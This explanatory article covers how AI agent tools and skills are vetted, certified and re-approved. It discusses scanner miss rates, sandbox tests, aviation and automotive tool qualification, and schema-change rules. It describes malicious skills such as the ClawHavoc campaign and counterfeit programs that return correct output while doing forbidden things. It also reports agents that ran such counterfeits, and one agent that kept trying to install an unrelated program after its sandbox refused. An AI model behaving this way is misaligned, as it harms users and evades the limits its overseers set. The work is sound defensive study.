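### The certification record

The engineer's result is a record that another person, or a host, can apply without repeating the review.

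| Entry | Ticket lookup |
|---|---|
| Version | 3.2.1, with the digest of the reviewed package |
| Permitted arguments | One ticket number of eight digits |
| Credential | Read-only key for the general support queue |
| Data returned | Customers' personal data and text written by customers |
| Environment | Sandbox with network access to the helpdesk only; the host version used in the tests |
| Session condition | After a lookup, a person approves outgoing messages and account changes |
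| Accepted effects | One helpdesk request, a copy saved for an hour and a local log |
| Exclusions | Search phrases, restricted queues, all other versions |
| Owner | The company's support systems manager |
| Reviewed and expires | 7 October 2026; 7 April 2027 |

The exclusions stop people from treating the approval as broader than it is. Some are known dangers, such as search phrases, and others are things the engineer didn't examine, such as version 3.3. The owner has to act if a condition stops holding, so the owner should be someone at the company rather than the tool's author.

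AWS wants tools to become available to agents only after a documented security review. It suggests recording each tool's name, approved version (which should be pinned), required permissions, data classification (how sensitive the data is), review date and expiration date. These fields cover about half of the table above, and they include no owner and no condition about other tools in the session. AWS puts limits on arguments in separate access rules, which a gateway between the agent and its tools applies to each call. This works as long as somebody keeps the rules and the record consistent.

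AWS is firmer on enforcement and lists a registry kept only as a document among the common mistakes, because agents can bypass it and call unapproved tools directly. On its five-level maturity scale, an organisation whose shared list depends on reviewers' discipline reaches only the second level. AWS's own gateway also needs care, because a newly added tool is immediately available to every agent that can reach the gateway unless an administrator adds rules restricting access.

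### What a directory listing promises

Most users will never see a record like this. They are more likely to find a tool in a directory run by the company that makes their AI product.

| Listing | Main checks | What it doesn't promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Community | An automatic scan for compliance with the directory's policy | That a person has tried the tools |
| Anthropic, Verified | The scan, then a functional test of each tool by reviewers | That the tools are safe with the user's own credentials and data |
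| OpenAI | The developer's identity, and whether descriptions and labels match behaviour | That an accurate label is permission to run a tool |

After the scan, Anthropic lists a connector (its name for an MCP server in the directory) as Community by default, and may later choose it for Verified review if it seems highly useful. Anthropic describes the Community and Verified labels as a quality signal and runs tools the same way under both. In Claude, tools labeled read-only can run without confirmation for each call, while destructive tools always require it. An author's read-only label can therefore remove the confirmation step for a tool in a Community connector that no person at Anthropic has tested. Users of these connectors rely heavily on the scan to catch false read-only labels.

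Missing labels are much easier to detect. According to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, they cause 30% of rejections. OpenAI requires explicit true or false values for three of the four hints, and its reviewers have also rejected labels that looked wrong. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a notice saying that the labels didn't appear to match the tool's behaviour and asking the developer to justify each one. OpenAI no longer asks for justifications, but developers can appeal if its automated review flags a label.

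OpenAI's definitions, unlike MCP's own, require the destructive label for actions that send something irreversibly, such as an email. OpenAI also says that being able to undo an action isn't enough reason to leave the label off. But it warns developers that labels "do not grant permission" and don't replace authorisation checks or human confirmation of irreversible operations.

Both companies ask the developer for a test account filled with sample data. Reviewers can find a broken tool with this account, but they learn little about the credentials a customer will supply. They would have no reason to notice that the broadband company was about to give the lookup tool an administrator's key.

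The developer keeps much of the responsibility after listing. Anthropic requires developers to warrant that ordinary use of their software complies with the law and to agree to respond promptly to security issues. Both companies exclude tools that transfer money, so neither has to judge whether such a tool is safe.

Published lists of risks can help reviewers check for gaps. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has a Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026, which AWS re:Post's *Secure Your AI Agents on AWS (Part 2)* maps to AWS products. Three entries are especially relevant here: tool misuse, problems in the agent's supply chain and unexpected code execution. Reviewers look for tool misuse mainly by checking arguments and credentials, for supply chain problems by checking origin and dependencies, and for unexpected code execution by running sandbox tests. A list of risks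 doesn't set a pass mark, so reviewers still have to decide what would justify refusal.

### How well automated vetting works

A public registry can't give every entry a review like the engineer's. ClawHub, which distributes skills for the agent framework OpenClaw, had at least 85,000 skills when researchers collected them this year. It relies on automated scanners, which have a mixed record so far. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the ClawHavoc campaign, which stole access keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets by placing nearly 1,200 malicious skills in an agent marketplace that already had official vetting tools.

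Skills are harder to check than ordinary tools. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that a host can check a tool's argument format before use but can verify a skill only partly. Much of a skill is plain-language instructions, and its effects depend on what the agent does with them. But the difference is smaller than it sounds, because checking the argument format wouldn't have revealed the lookup tool's analytics call either.

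*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) runs a smaller test on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) compares scanners on skills from sources that its own detector was not trained on.

| Scanner and setting | Test | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
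|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, an agent with the Qwen3.6 model | Yang and colleagues | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| ClawHub's own fixed rules | Yang and colleagues | 92.6% | 0% |
| Cisco, fixed rules | Yang and colleagues | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| Cisco, rules plus Qwen3.6 | Yang and colleagues | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| Cisco, any alert counts | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 8.8% | 55% |
| Cisco, with a small language model | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 15% | 67% |
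| Cisco, local analysis | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 97.5% | 1.1% |

Cisco's scanner missed from 4.9% to 97.5% of malicious skills, depending on its settings and the dataset. Knowing that a skill "passed Cisco's scanner" therefore means little without knowing the scanner's version, its settings and the model behind it. Other scanners vary too. On one set of skills from a public registry, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard scored 0.16 with one model and 0.79 with another. The score reflects both missed malicious skills and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

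Yang and colleagues' best result would produce mostly false alarms in a registry, where a far smaller share of skills is malicious than in their test. They cite an earlier survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. At that rate, 10,000 skills would include about 16 malicious ones. With skill-vetter's error rates, a registry would block 15 of them along with about 630 harmless skills, so only about one blocked skill in 43 would be malicious. That share would be higher during a campaign like ClawHavoc and lower if the survey overcounted. When Yang and colleagues rechecked the survey's 157 skills, they confirmed only 95 as malicious.

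A high false alarm rate is less of a problem when the scanner is used only to decide which tools keep their approval prompts. Users of a wrongly flagged tool then have to make some extra clicks, whereas blocking the tool would remove it from the registry. Combining methods may also help. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), two detectors both flagged 133 skills from live marketplaces, and only three of these were false alarms.

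Many false alarms happen because a scanner detects sensitive access but misclassifies its purpose. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind wrongly blocked skills, and 36% concerned access to credentials or local data. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued the key. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), by the maintainers of a research library, reports the same recurring error. The broadband company's lookup tool could also trigger such an alarm, since it reads a key and sends it to the helpdesk. The alarm would be wrong about the author's intentions, but it would flag the administrator's key, which did need attention.

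Malicious skills escape detection for different reasons. Fixed rules do badly when the harm is in plain-language instructions instead of code. On one dataset of this kind, Cisco's rules caught 7.5% of malicious skills, and adding a language model raised this to 96.8%. But language models can also dismiss threats they have detected, which happened in 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions in response, which improved its average score in eight of nine settings.

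Spending more on the model doesn't reliably help. At Yang and colleagues' prices, using skill-vetter to check all 85,130 ClawHub skills they collected would cost about $100 with Qwen3.6 and $43,000 with GPT-5.4. The cheaper model missed slightly more malicious skills (7.0% against 5.4%) but flagged far fewer benign ones (6.3% against 30.8%).

These scanners mostly look for malicious authors, but a reviewer also needs to know whether a skill written by an honest author could do harm. Yang and colleagues left out such skills because the scanners don't treat them as a separate category. The payment tool that pays whomever the model names belongs in this group, so even a perfect detector of malicious skills could approve it.

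### What only appears when the code runs

A scanner that reads files can find code that can contact another computer, but it often can't tell whether that code will run, with what arguments, or what the other computer will send back. Code that a skill downloads later isn't in the package. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limit in its public ranking of skills. The model that produces the ranking reads instructions and code but runs nothing, so it can only infer what would happen if the skill ran.

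In their separate benchmark, the team ran some skills in a sandbox. One was presented as a daily updater. When asked for a routine version check, the agent using it tried to install an unrelated trading program, and kept trying for seven minutes after the sandbox denied it administrator rights. Two scanners had already marked the skill as suspicious, but the agent never received their warnings. Scan results have to reach the person or system that decides whether a tool can run.

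The benchmark is weaker evidence of how much static scanning misses. It has 78 malicious and 22 benign skills. VirusTotal, a widely used malware scanning service, missed 63 of the malicious ones, and ClawHub's scanner missed 49. But a language model that only read the files flagged all 78, so these misses don't show that detecting the malicious skills required running them. The researchers also ran a skill in the sandbox only if another scanner had already flagged it. These runs confirmed harm in six cases.

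The perfect score also calls for caution. Hossain and colleagues' system marked between 35% and 95% of skills as vulnerable, depending on the model. The test included only 22 benign skills, and a system with a 10% false alarm rate would still raise no false alarms on that many about one time in ten.

Sandbox tests can also miss problems, because a tester sees only what happens during the test. The engineer needed twenty calls to discover the analytics connection and would have missed it with ten. She could have found it by reading the package's code without running anything, but only if she had known which of the 38 packages to read. The two methods work best together, because reviewers can use sandbox results to decide which code to read and use the code to decide what to test.

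### A sound tool in a faulty host

A tool can pass every step and still run unsafely if the host has a fault. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 446 published notices of security flaws in OpenClaw's source code. They argue that the model, the tools and the sandbox can each be correct while the agent as a whole is unsafe, because the code connecting them may not preserve the guarantees that each relies on. Some of the flaws involve permission checks that are missing or that a caller can bypass.

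Automated checks of hosts are also incomplete. The researchers wrote search rules based on the first 229 notices and tested them on the 217 later ones. One version found 75.1% of the later flaws, compared with 13.8% for a standard set of rules. But on current code, the new rules raised so many doubtful alarms that people had to sort through them by hand. All the notices come from one project, so they don't show how common such flaws are in other hosts.

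For the ticket lookup, a faulty host could fail to enforce the eight-digit limit or to request approval before a message goes out. It couldn't use the lookup tool to delete a ticket, because the helpdesk enforces the read-only key. If the sandbox runs separately from the host, the limit on network connections would also hold. The engineer therefore names the host version on the record and prefers limits that something other than the host enforces.

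## How much evidence is enough to drop the approval step

The engineer at the broadband company let the ticket lookup run without approval after 200 clean test calls. No number of tests can prove that every future call will be acceptable, so she had to decide how many were enough. That depends on how many harmful calls people were catching at the approval prompt. If they were catching most of them, the evidence has to be strong enough to make up for losing that check, but if they were approving everything, removing the prompt changes little.

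### What the prompt is worth

Each prompt takes up somebody's time, and once in a while it prevents a loss. Four quantities decide whether it is worth keeping:

- *p* is the chance that a call is harmful.
- *h* is the chance that the person would have stopped a harmful call.
- *L* is the loss if a harmful call goes ahead.
- *k* is the cost of asking.

Dropping the prompt pays when

*p* × *h* × *L* < *k*.

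The left side is the average loss that the prompt prevents per call. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent pays a company's suppliers, one call in 10,000 is harmful, and the person would stop 30% of the harmful calls. Each prompt takes 15 seconds from someone whose time costs $60 an hour, so asking costs $0.25. If a harmful payment loses $5,000, the prompt prevents an average loss of $0.15 per call, which is less than it costs. If a harmful payment loses $50,000, the prompt prevents $1.50 per call and is worth keeping.

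*h* is uncertain, since it was about 60% for Yan's participants but 13.6% for the developers in Anthropic's test. With a $5,000 loss, the prompt is worth $0.30 at the higher rate and about $0.07 at the lower one, so the decision depends on which group the company's staff resemble. With a $50,000 loss, the prompt is worth keeping at either rate. If another check stays in place, such as an automated approver, *h* should include only the harmful calls that the person would stop and the other check would miss.

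Careless reviewing makes *h* small, which favours dropping the prompt but doesn't make the tool safer. In the $5,000 case, unattended payments cause an average loss of $0.50 per call. With the prompt, the average loss is $0.35 and asking costs another $0.25, for a total of $0.60. Dropping the prompt saves $0.10 per call, but if the agent saves the company less than $0.50 per payment, it isn't worth using with or without the prompt.

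### Objections to using an average

The comparison treats *p* as a fixed property of the tool, but *p* also depends on the inputs, which an attacker can choose. It might be one in 10,000 for ordinary invoices. But someone who finds an invoice that fools the agent will send more like it, and for those *p* is close to 1.

Many losses can also happen at the same time. If 2,000 companies use the same payment tool, one flaw could cost each of them $5,000 on the same day, or $10 million in total. The average loss of a few cents per call would be the same if these losses were spread over several years, but they would then be much easier to absorb.

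Some losses are not worth risking for any benefit. A hospital shouldn't accept a small chance of sending a patient's records to a stranger in order to save a nurse 15 seconds, because the patient would bear the loss and get none of the benefit.

Hard limits enforced by something other than the model or the tool remove much of the need for this evidence. The company could let the agent pay only suppliers that a person has already approved, up to $200 per payment and $1,000 a day, and keep the approval prompt for everything else. An attacker who fooled the agent every time could then take at most $1,000 a day, and only by controlling an approved supplier's account. The company can accept that risk without knowing *p*.

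Even if each company limits its losses to $1,000 a day, a flaw that affects all 2,000 companies using the tool could cost them $2 million in a day. The vendor could release the tool to 50 companies first, which would hold the worst daily loss to $50,000 while any early problems emerge. If a loss is unacceptable in any amount, the limit has to make it impossible. A hospital, for example, could give the agent a credential that can't open patient records.

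Hard limits work only when someone can state the harm in terms that software can check. A cap on payments is easy to write, but no similar rule can identify a message that would offend a job applicant. A recruiter whose agent writes to applicants could restrict it to messages she has written in advance, or keep approving each message herself.

### What clean tests show

If a tool's true failure rate is *r*, the chance that *n* independent calls all succeed is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. A tool with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

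After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At 10,000 calls a day, that would be about ten failures a day. After the engineer's 200 clean calls, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or nine of the support staff's 600 daily lookups. Her approval was reasonable because she had also read the tool's code and narrowed its credentials, but the tests would have been weak evidence on their own.

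In the cost comparison, dropping the prompt is worthwhile when *p* is below *k*/(*hL*). It takes about 3*hL*/*k* clean runs to show that *p* is below this threshold. The table uses the same illustrative figures for *h* and *k*.

| Loss from a harmful call | Highest acceptable *p* | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1 in 240 | 720 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 18,000 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 180,000 |

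Capping payments at $200 instead of $50,000 reduces the testing required by a factor of 250, so limiting the loss is often easier than proving it is rare. The test runs must also include the model choosing the tool calls, because the model specifies the supplier.

The 3/*n* bound assumes that test calls are independent and similar to real ones. The first version of the ticket lookup contacted an analytics company after every twentieth call. If its counter reset at each restart, a tester who restarted it after every ten calls could make 10,000 calls and never see this happen. The bound on the failure rate would then be 0.03%, although in continuous use one call in twenty would leak a customer's email address.

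The bound also applies only to the kinds of input included in the tests. Thousands of clean runs on genuine invoices don't show how the agent handles a forged one. A tester can add forged invoices, but the result then covers only the forgeries the tester thought of, and an attacker will look for others.

### Correct outputs that hide unsafe execution

A run counts as clean only if the tester would have noticed a failure. Many tests check whether the tool returned the right answer, but a tool can return the right answer and also do something its user would have refused. For example, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a program that finds and removes personal information. A copy that appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, offered the same function but also loaded software that steals information.

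*SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem. Each trial gives an agent an ordinary task, such as removing personal details from a document, and three similarly named programs that can do it. All three return the same output, but one, the counterfeit, also does something the task forbids. Depending on the task, it sends out a network message, writes outside the target folder or reads an unrelated file. The agent can inspect the code before choosing, and a sandbox records what the chosen program does.

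The full study has 7,549 trials. In the main comparison, 20 models attempted 75 trials each, and agents ran the counterfeit in 167 of the 1,500. The output was correct in all 167, so a tester who looked only at outputs would have missed them all. Agents ran the counterfeit in 162 of the 500 trials where it was listed first, but in five of the other 1,000.

Seven of the models never ran the counterfeit in that comparison. The researchers then gave these models one program at a time, and the models ran the counterfeit in 55 of the 175 trials where it was the only option. Their perfect record had depended on having a safer program to choose, and an agent with only one approved tool for a job may not have that choice.

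Xu and colleagues also prove that checking outputs can't solve the problem, using much the same reasoning as Zhang and colleagues' proof about approval records. If two runs have the same request, input and output, and each is equally likely to be the unsafe one, no rule based only on this information can identify the unsafe run more than half the time.

More output checks would therefore not have helped. Recording files and connections during a single run would have exposed any of these counterfeits, because each one misbehaves on every test input. Real tools can be harder to catch, as the ticket lookup was. The 167 in 1,500 isn't an estimate of how often agents encounter such tools, since the researchers put a counterfeit in every trial.

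The results are also relevant to whether an agent could vet tools in place of a person. In one set of 60 trials with the counterfeit program listed first, agents ran it 27 times, each time after opening the file that contained the forbidden code. When instructed to compare all three programs, they never ran it. But comparing the programs worked less well when the forbidden code was in a file that the main program loads, and it made almost no difference on two new tasks (25 failures in 60 trials, versus 26 without it).

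### Tool qualification in aviation

Aircraft engineers have long had to decide when a program can replace a human check. DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and DO-330 is its companion for the tools engineers use to write and test that software. Under these standards, a tool needs qualification only if it replaces or reduces a required process and nobody verifies its output. Qualification is a documented demonstration that the tool is dependable enough for its job.

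DO-178C, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, requires confidence "at least equivalent" to the processes the tool replaces. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that the drafters wanted to encourage automation as long as the tools were at least as dependable as the manual work. Like the cost comparison, this standard is relative, but it compares the tool with the process that DO-178C prescribes. Careless reviewers therefore don't lower this requirement, although they do lower one that uses an *h* measured from their behaviour.

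How much evidence a tool needs depends on how the engineers use it and on how serious a failure of the aircraft software would be, rated from level A (most serious) to level D. The table follows Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools. TQL stands for tool qualification level, and TQL-1 is the strictest.

| Use of the tool | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
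| It checks for errors, and its result also justifies dropping or reducing another process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It only checks for errors | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The middle row is the closest to dropping an approval prompt. Pothon explains that aviation relies on several layers of checking, and that using a tool to justify removing one requires more confidence in the tool. For software at levels A and B, the requirements for such a tool must describe everything it does, and someone must verify that the tool meets them. By the same reasoning, a scanner that looks for malicious skills needs stronger evidence if a pass also removes the user's approval prompt than if the scanner only adds a warning.

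Qualification covers a particular use of a tool. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) makes the tool's user fully responsible for qualification, although the supplier can provide test reports and other evidence. According to *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024), engineers need to qualify only the functions they rely on if they show that the tool's other functions can't interfere. A company could similarly approve one tool on a server without approving the rest. Guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), calls for an impact analysis when a previously qualified tool or its operating environment changes.

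### Tool qualification in cars

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, classifies each use of a tool by two factors. Tool impact (TI) is whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault into the vehicle or leave one undetected. Tool error detection (TD) is how likely the tool's error is to be prevented or detected. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* gives the standard's table for combining the two ratings into a tool confidence level (TCL). A higher TCL means the tool needs more evidence, the reverse of aviation's numbering.

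| Tool impact | Error detection | Confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no such error is possible | Any | TCL1 | Not needed |
| TI2: such an error is possible | TD1: high confidence | TCL1 | Not needed |
| TI2 | TD2: medium confidence | TCL2 | Needed |
| TI2 | TD3: anything less | TCL3 | Needed |

Reactive Systems applied the table to its own testing program. Wrongly reporting a difference between two outputs is rated TCL1, presumably because an engineer will look into the report and find the mistake. Missing a real difference is rated TCL3, because nobody has a reason to look. For the same reason, an AI tool that reports success after failing is worse than one that returns an error.

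Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* defines error detection to include prevention, so a company can lower a tool's confidence level by restricting how people use it. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues tried this on 37 tools that one manufacturer used to develop automotive software. At first, 11 of the tools needed qualification. Only one did after the manufacturer added checks and restrictions, many of them as simple as having someone inspect a log. The analysis took an average of two days per tool. This was a single case, and most of the team worked for the company that sells the analysis software, but it supports the idea that adding a safeguard can take less work than gathering more evidence about a tool.

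We can apply the same table to two AI tools from earlier examples by replacing "a fault in the vehicle" with "an effect the user wouldn't accept".

The file editor works in a project under version control. A bad edit could damage the software, so the editor's impact is TI2. If a programmer reads every change before anyone uses it and automated tests also run, TD1 is defensible. That gives TCL1, so the editor can run unattended without qualification. If the programmer only skims the changes, TD2 is more realistic, and the editor needs qualification at TCL2.

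The recruiter's messaging tool could reveal another candidate's salary, so its impact is also TI2. Without an approval prompt, nobody sees the message before the applicant does, which makes the tool TD3 and TCL3. With a prompt, it is hard to claim better than TD2, given how many unrequested actions people approve. If the host allows only fixed messages that the recruiter has written, the tool can't reveal a salary, so for that danger it reaches TCL1 without a prompt.

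### Where the analogy breaks

Aircraft and car makers use these tools during product development. If a compiler introduces a fault, engineers have months of testing to find it before anyone flies or drives. An AI tool often acts on the real system immediately, so detecting a fault should count only if it happens early enough to prevent or undo the harm.

A compiler's input also usually comes from engineers who want the compiler to work, whereas an agent may read text from someone trying to misuse its tools. A high confidence rating based on ordinary use can be wrong once someone looks for a way around the checks.

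Qualifying a tool means checking it against written requirements. The requirements for the ticket lookup are clear. It should return the ticket with the given number and have no effects beyond a few listed ones. Nobody can write equally complete requirements for which message an agent should send an applicant. An organisation can therefore qualify the messaging tool and the limits around it, but it can't qualify the model's choice of message in the same way.

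The work would also be hard to extend to public registries. Slotosch and colleagues needed two days to analyse one tool. At that pace, and at the growth rate Afsar found, analysing the servers added to the official MCP registry in a single day would take 390 days of work, not including the time to qualify them.

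## Which changes to a tool end its approval

The engineer at the broadband company approved version 3.2.1 of the ticket lookup. If the software firm releases version 3.3, the host could keep running the lookup unattended, prompt the staff to approve it again, or block it until the engineer reviews it. In aviation, somebody would first analyse the impact of the change. A host usually has to choose automatically, and it can compare the new version only with what the engineer recorded when she approved the old one.

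### What an approval is attached to

The record might contain the tool's name, its version number or a digest, which is a short string computed from a file. In practice, any change to the file changes the digest. The host can compute a digest from the tool's code or from its definition. The definition consists of the name, description and input schema that the server publishes for the model. The input schema describes the arguments the tool accepts in machine-readable form.

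| Approval attached to | What the host checks | What can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A tool with this name exists | Everything else, including the arguments and the code |
| Version number | The author gives the same number | Code republished under the same number, and dependencies that the author didn't fix at exact versions |
| Digest of the definition | The name, description and arguments are the same | The code, and with it the effects of every call |
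| Digest of the code | The package is identical | Anything outside the package, such as credentials, settings and outside services |
| Behaviour | Tests show the same effects as before | Effects that the tests don't trigger |

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reports official releases that behave differently despite having the same definition. Two releases of the protocol's reference server for Git, a version control program, have the same relevant definition, but the older one creates a file in response to a call that the newer one rejects. Similarly, version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, accepts a call in read-only mode that can change the database, whereas version 0.22.6 refuses it. A host that compared only definitions would treat each pair of releases as the same tool.

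In other cases the tool's definition changes but the call stays the same. When an agent asks GitHub's server to create a project and gives only its name, version 1.4 makes the project private and version 1.3 makes it public. If an administrator went back to version 1.3 while a call was waiting for approval, the user would get a public project after approving a private one.

A digest of the code would distinguish all these releases, but a host can compute it only if it has the code. It can't do this for a remote server, whose operator can replace the program at any time. Even a local tool can become more dangerous while its digest stays the same. For example, the ticket lookup's code would not change if the tool were given the administrator's key that the engineer rejected.

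Users care most about behaviour, but nobody can record all of a tool's behaviour in a form that a host can compare. The engineer's record therefore has several entries, each covering some of what the others leave out.

### Compatible updates that widen a tool

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows why a tool's approval needs a different test from the one software developers use to judge whether an update is disruptive. Developers check whether everything that used to work still works. The paper's first example is Desktop Commander, a server that can run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, the tool that runs them accepts only a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also accepts an argument called "shell", with any text as its value.

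Every old call remains valid, but the model can now choose which program interprets a command. A user may have allowed certain commands based on what they do in one particular shell, and a different program can interpret the same text differently.

Let C be the set of calls that a schema accepts. An update is backward compatible if

C(old) ⊆ C(new).

In words, the new schema accepts every call that the old one accepted. Now let A be the set of values, and combinations of values, that calls can give to the arguments that carry authority. The update is non-amplifying if

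A(new) ⊆ A(old).

The model therefore can't do anything new with those arguments. Backward compatibility doesn't protect an approval, because it allows a tool to accept calls that it didn't accept when it was approved. Suppose a user has approved a file reader whose schema accepts two folders, "Invoices" and "Reports".

| The new version accepts | Backward compatible? | Non-amplifying? |
|---|---|---|
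| "Invoices" | No | Yes |
| "Invoices", "Reports" and "Contracts" | Yes | No |
| "Invoices" and "Contracts" | No | No |
| The same two folders, and a choice of page size | Yes | Yes, if page size carries no authority |

Ameur and colleagues define an argument as carrying authority if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how the action runs. They exclude filters and page numbers, which is debatable, because the ticket lookup's search phrase is arguably a filter and the engineer had good reason to rule it out. But their rule treats every argument as carrying authority unless the host's own list marks it as harmless, so a dishonest tool author gains nothing by giving a dangerous argument a harmless-sounding name.

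The definition also covers arguments that the model leaves out. It treats each one as having the default value stated in the schema or, if there is none, a special value meaning that the server chooses. Changing a stated default from "private" to "public" is therefore amplifying, even though the schema accepts the same calls. Removing a required folder argument is also amplifying, because the server then chooses the folder.

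### The re-approval rule

When a server publishes a new definition of an approved tool, the host follows these steps and stops at the first one that determines whether the approval still holds.

1. Ask the user if the server's launch command or reported name has changed.
2. Ask if the host's own list now marks an argument as harmless that it used to treat as carrying authority.
3. Ask if a hint has become more worrying, for example because the server no longer labels the tool read-only.
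4. Keep the approval if the input schema is unchanged.
5. Ask if the old schema contains rules that link arguments to each other, or if the host can't work out part of it.
6. Ask if the schema has a new argument where it used to reject extra ones, or has started to accept arguments it doesn't name. Also ask if an existing argument has become optional, has a new default, accepts an empty value for the first time, or has disappeared after being required or having a default.
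7. For each argument, check that the old schema accepted every value that the new one accepts. Ask unless the answer is a clear yes.
8. Keep the approval and add the decision to a signed log.

Steps 6 and 7 skip arguments on the host's harmless list. The Desktop Commander update stops at step 6 because it adds a "shell" argument to a schema that used to reject extra arguments. The host then hides the tool from the model and refuses calls to it. The user can approve the new version, set tighter limits or reject it.

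Step 5 is needed because step 7 checks each argument separately. Suppose a tool requires either a document's number or its full path, and an update makes both optional. The old schema already let a call omit one or the other, so neither omission is new by itself. But a call can now omit both, which leaves the server to choose the document. The host asks the user about such changes instead of trying to analyse how the arguments are linked.

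A series of small updates can't bypass the rule if each step is correct. If version 2 allows nothing beyond version 1, and version 3 allows nothing beyond version 2, then version 3 allows nothing beyond version 1. Ameur and colleagues checked this proof by computer. The program that compares two schemas has been tested but has no such proof.

In those tests, the first set of 600 artificial changes included 330 that were amplifying. The version of the rule that the paper's reviewers saw let 27 of the 330 through without triggering a question. Of these 27 changes, 24 removed a required argument or one with a default. After the researchers fixed the rule, it missed no amplifying changes in that set and none of the 333 in a second set. The same generator produced both sets, so the rule could still contain other kinds of mistake. The fixed rule also triggered a question for 46% of the artificial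 changes that weren't amplifying.

### What re-approval would cost

To see how real tools change, Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and compared each release with the next one sampled from the same server. They found 1,197 changes to tools' input schemas. Of these, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those 580 widened something.

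Many of these widenings may make little practical difference. In 129 of the compatible changes, for example, the schema began to accept arguments it doesn't name, which the code may ignore. The researchers therefore also counted changes that added or widened an argument that carries authority. A program that judged arguments by their names flagged 84 changes. Human reviewers confirmed 66 of these and found ten more that the program had missed, for a total of at least 76.

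They then counted how many times a user would have to approve an existing tool again under different rules.

| Rule | Re-approvals | What passes without a question |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | New behaviour behind the same definition |
| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | The same, and new descriptions |
| SchemaCaps, with every argument carrying authority | 645 | The same, and changes that only narrow the schema |
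| Ask only if an old call might stop working | 617 | All 412 compatible widenings |

SchemaCaps requires only 28 more questions than the compatibility rule, but most of its questions are about different changes. Based on the paper's counts, the two have only about 220 questions in common. Under the compatibility rule, users would mostly get questions about updates that might break something. Developers need to know about those updates, but whether an update might break something is weak evidence of whether it is safe.

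SchemaCaps requires 68% fewer questions than full pinning, partly because it ignores changes to a tool's description or title alone, which account for 807 of the 2,004 questions under full pinning. But a tool's description influences when and how a model uses it, and a malicious author can put instructions there. A host that used SchemaCaps and also asked about every changed description would need at least about 1,450 questions, which is at most 28% fewer than full pinning.

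A simpler rule is to ask for approval again whenever the new schema accepts a call that the old one didn't. This rule would have led to 693 questions. It would also have missed seven changes that SchemaCaps classifies as amplifying, because it doesn't account for what happens when the model leaves an argument out. A host's developer could still reasonably prefer it, since SchemaCaps is harder to build and can take up to ten seconds to compare two schemas.

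The questions would also be unevenly spread. Under SchemaCaps, an update to a popular third-party server led to about 2.7 questions on average, compared with 0.12 for an official reference server. One mobile automation server added two file path arguments to 37 tools. A host could reasonably combine the resulting questions into one, but the counts don't allow for that. Ameur and colleagues concede that 645 questions could still lead people to approve without reading, and they haven't tested how many users would find unnecessary.

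A host could avoid some of the questions by limiting the model to the old schema. Every old call is still valid after a compatible update, so the Desktop Commander user could keep using the two original arguments while the host rejects any call that includes "shell". The user would have to make a decision only if they wanted the new feature. This protects the user from new arguments but not from new code, which might handle the old calls differently.

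### Limits of the pilot

The 84 flagged changes come from six servers, and two of those account for 62. The pilot flagged 14.5% of compatible changes, but this share ranged from 3.5% to 25.2% when the researchers repeatedly resampled their servers. The pilot therefore shows that such changes happen, but not how common they are. It covers official servers and the most downloaded third-party ones on one package registry. It leaves out remote servers, which their operators can change without anyone installing anything.

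Whether an argument carries authority is also partly a matter of opinion. Two of the researchers labelled 176 arguments separately and agreed on 84%, and the third settled the rest. The wider figure of 412 doesn't depend on these labels.

More fundamentally, comparing schemas cannot detect new behaviour behind an unchanged schema. In a staged test, Ameur and colleagues changed what a server did without changing its schema, and the harmful call succeeded under every rule they tried, including pinning. A host that compared only definitions would likewise miss the new behaviour in the Git and DBHub releases. SchemaCaps does slightly worse than pinning when an author hides new behaviour in an update that also narrows the schema, because pinning would prompt the user to look at the update.

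### What hosts and directories do now

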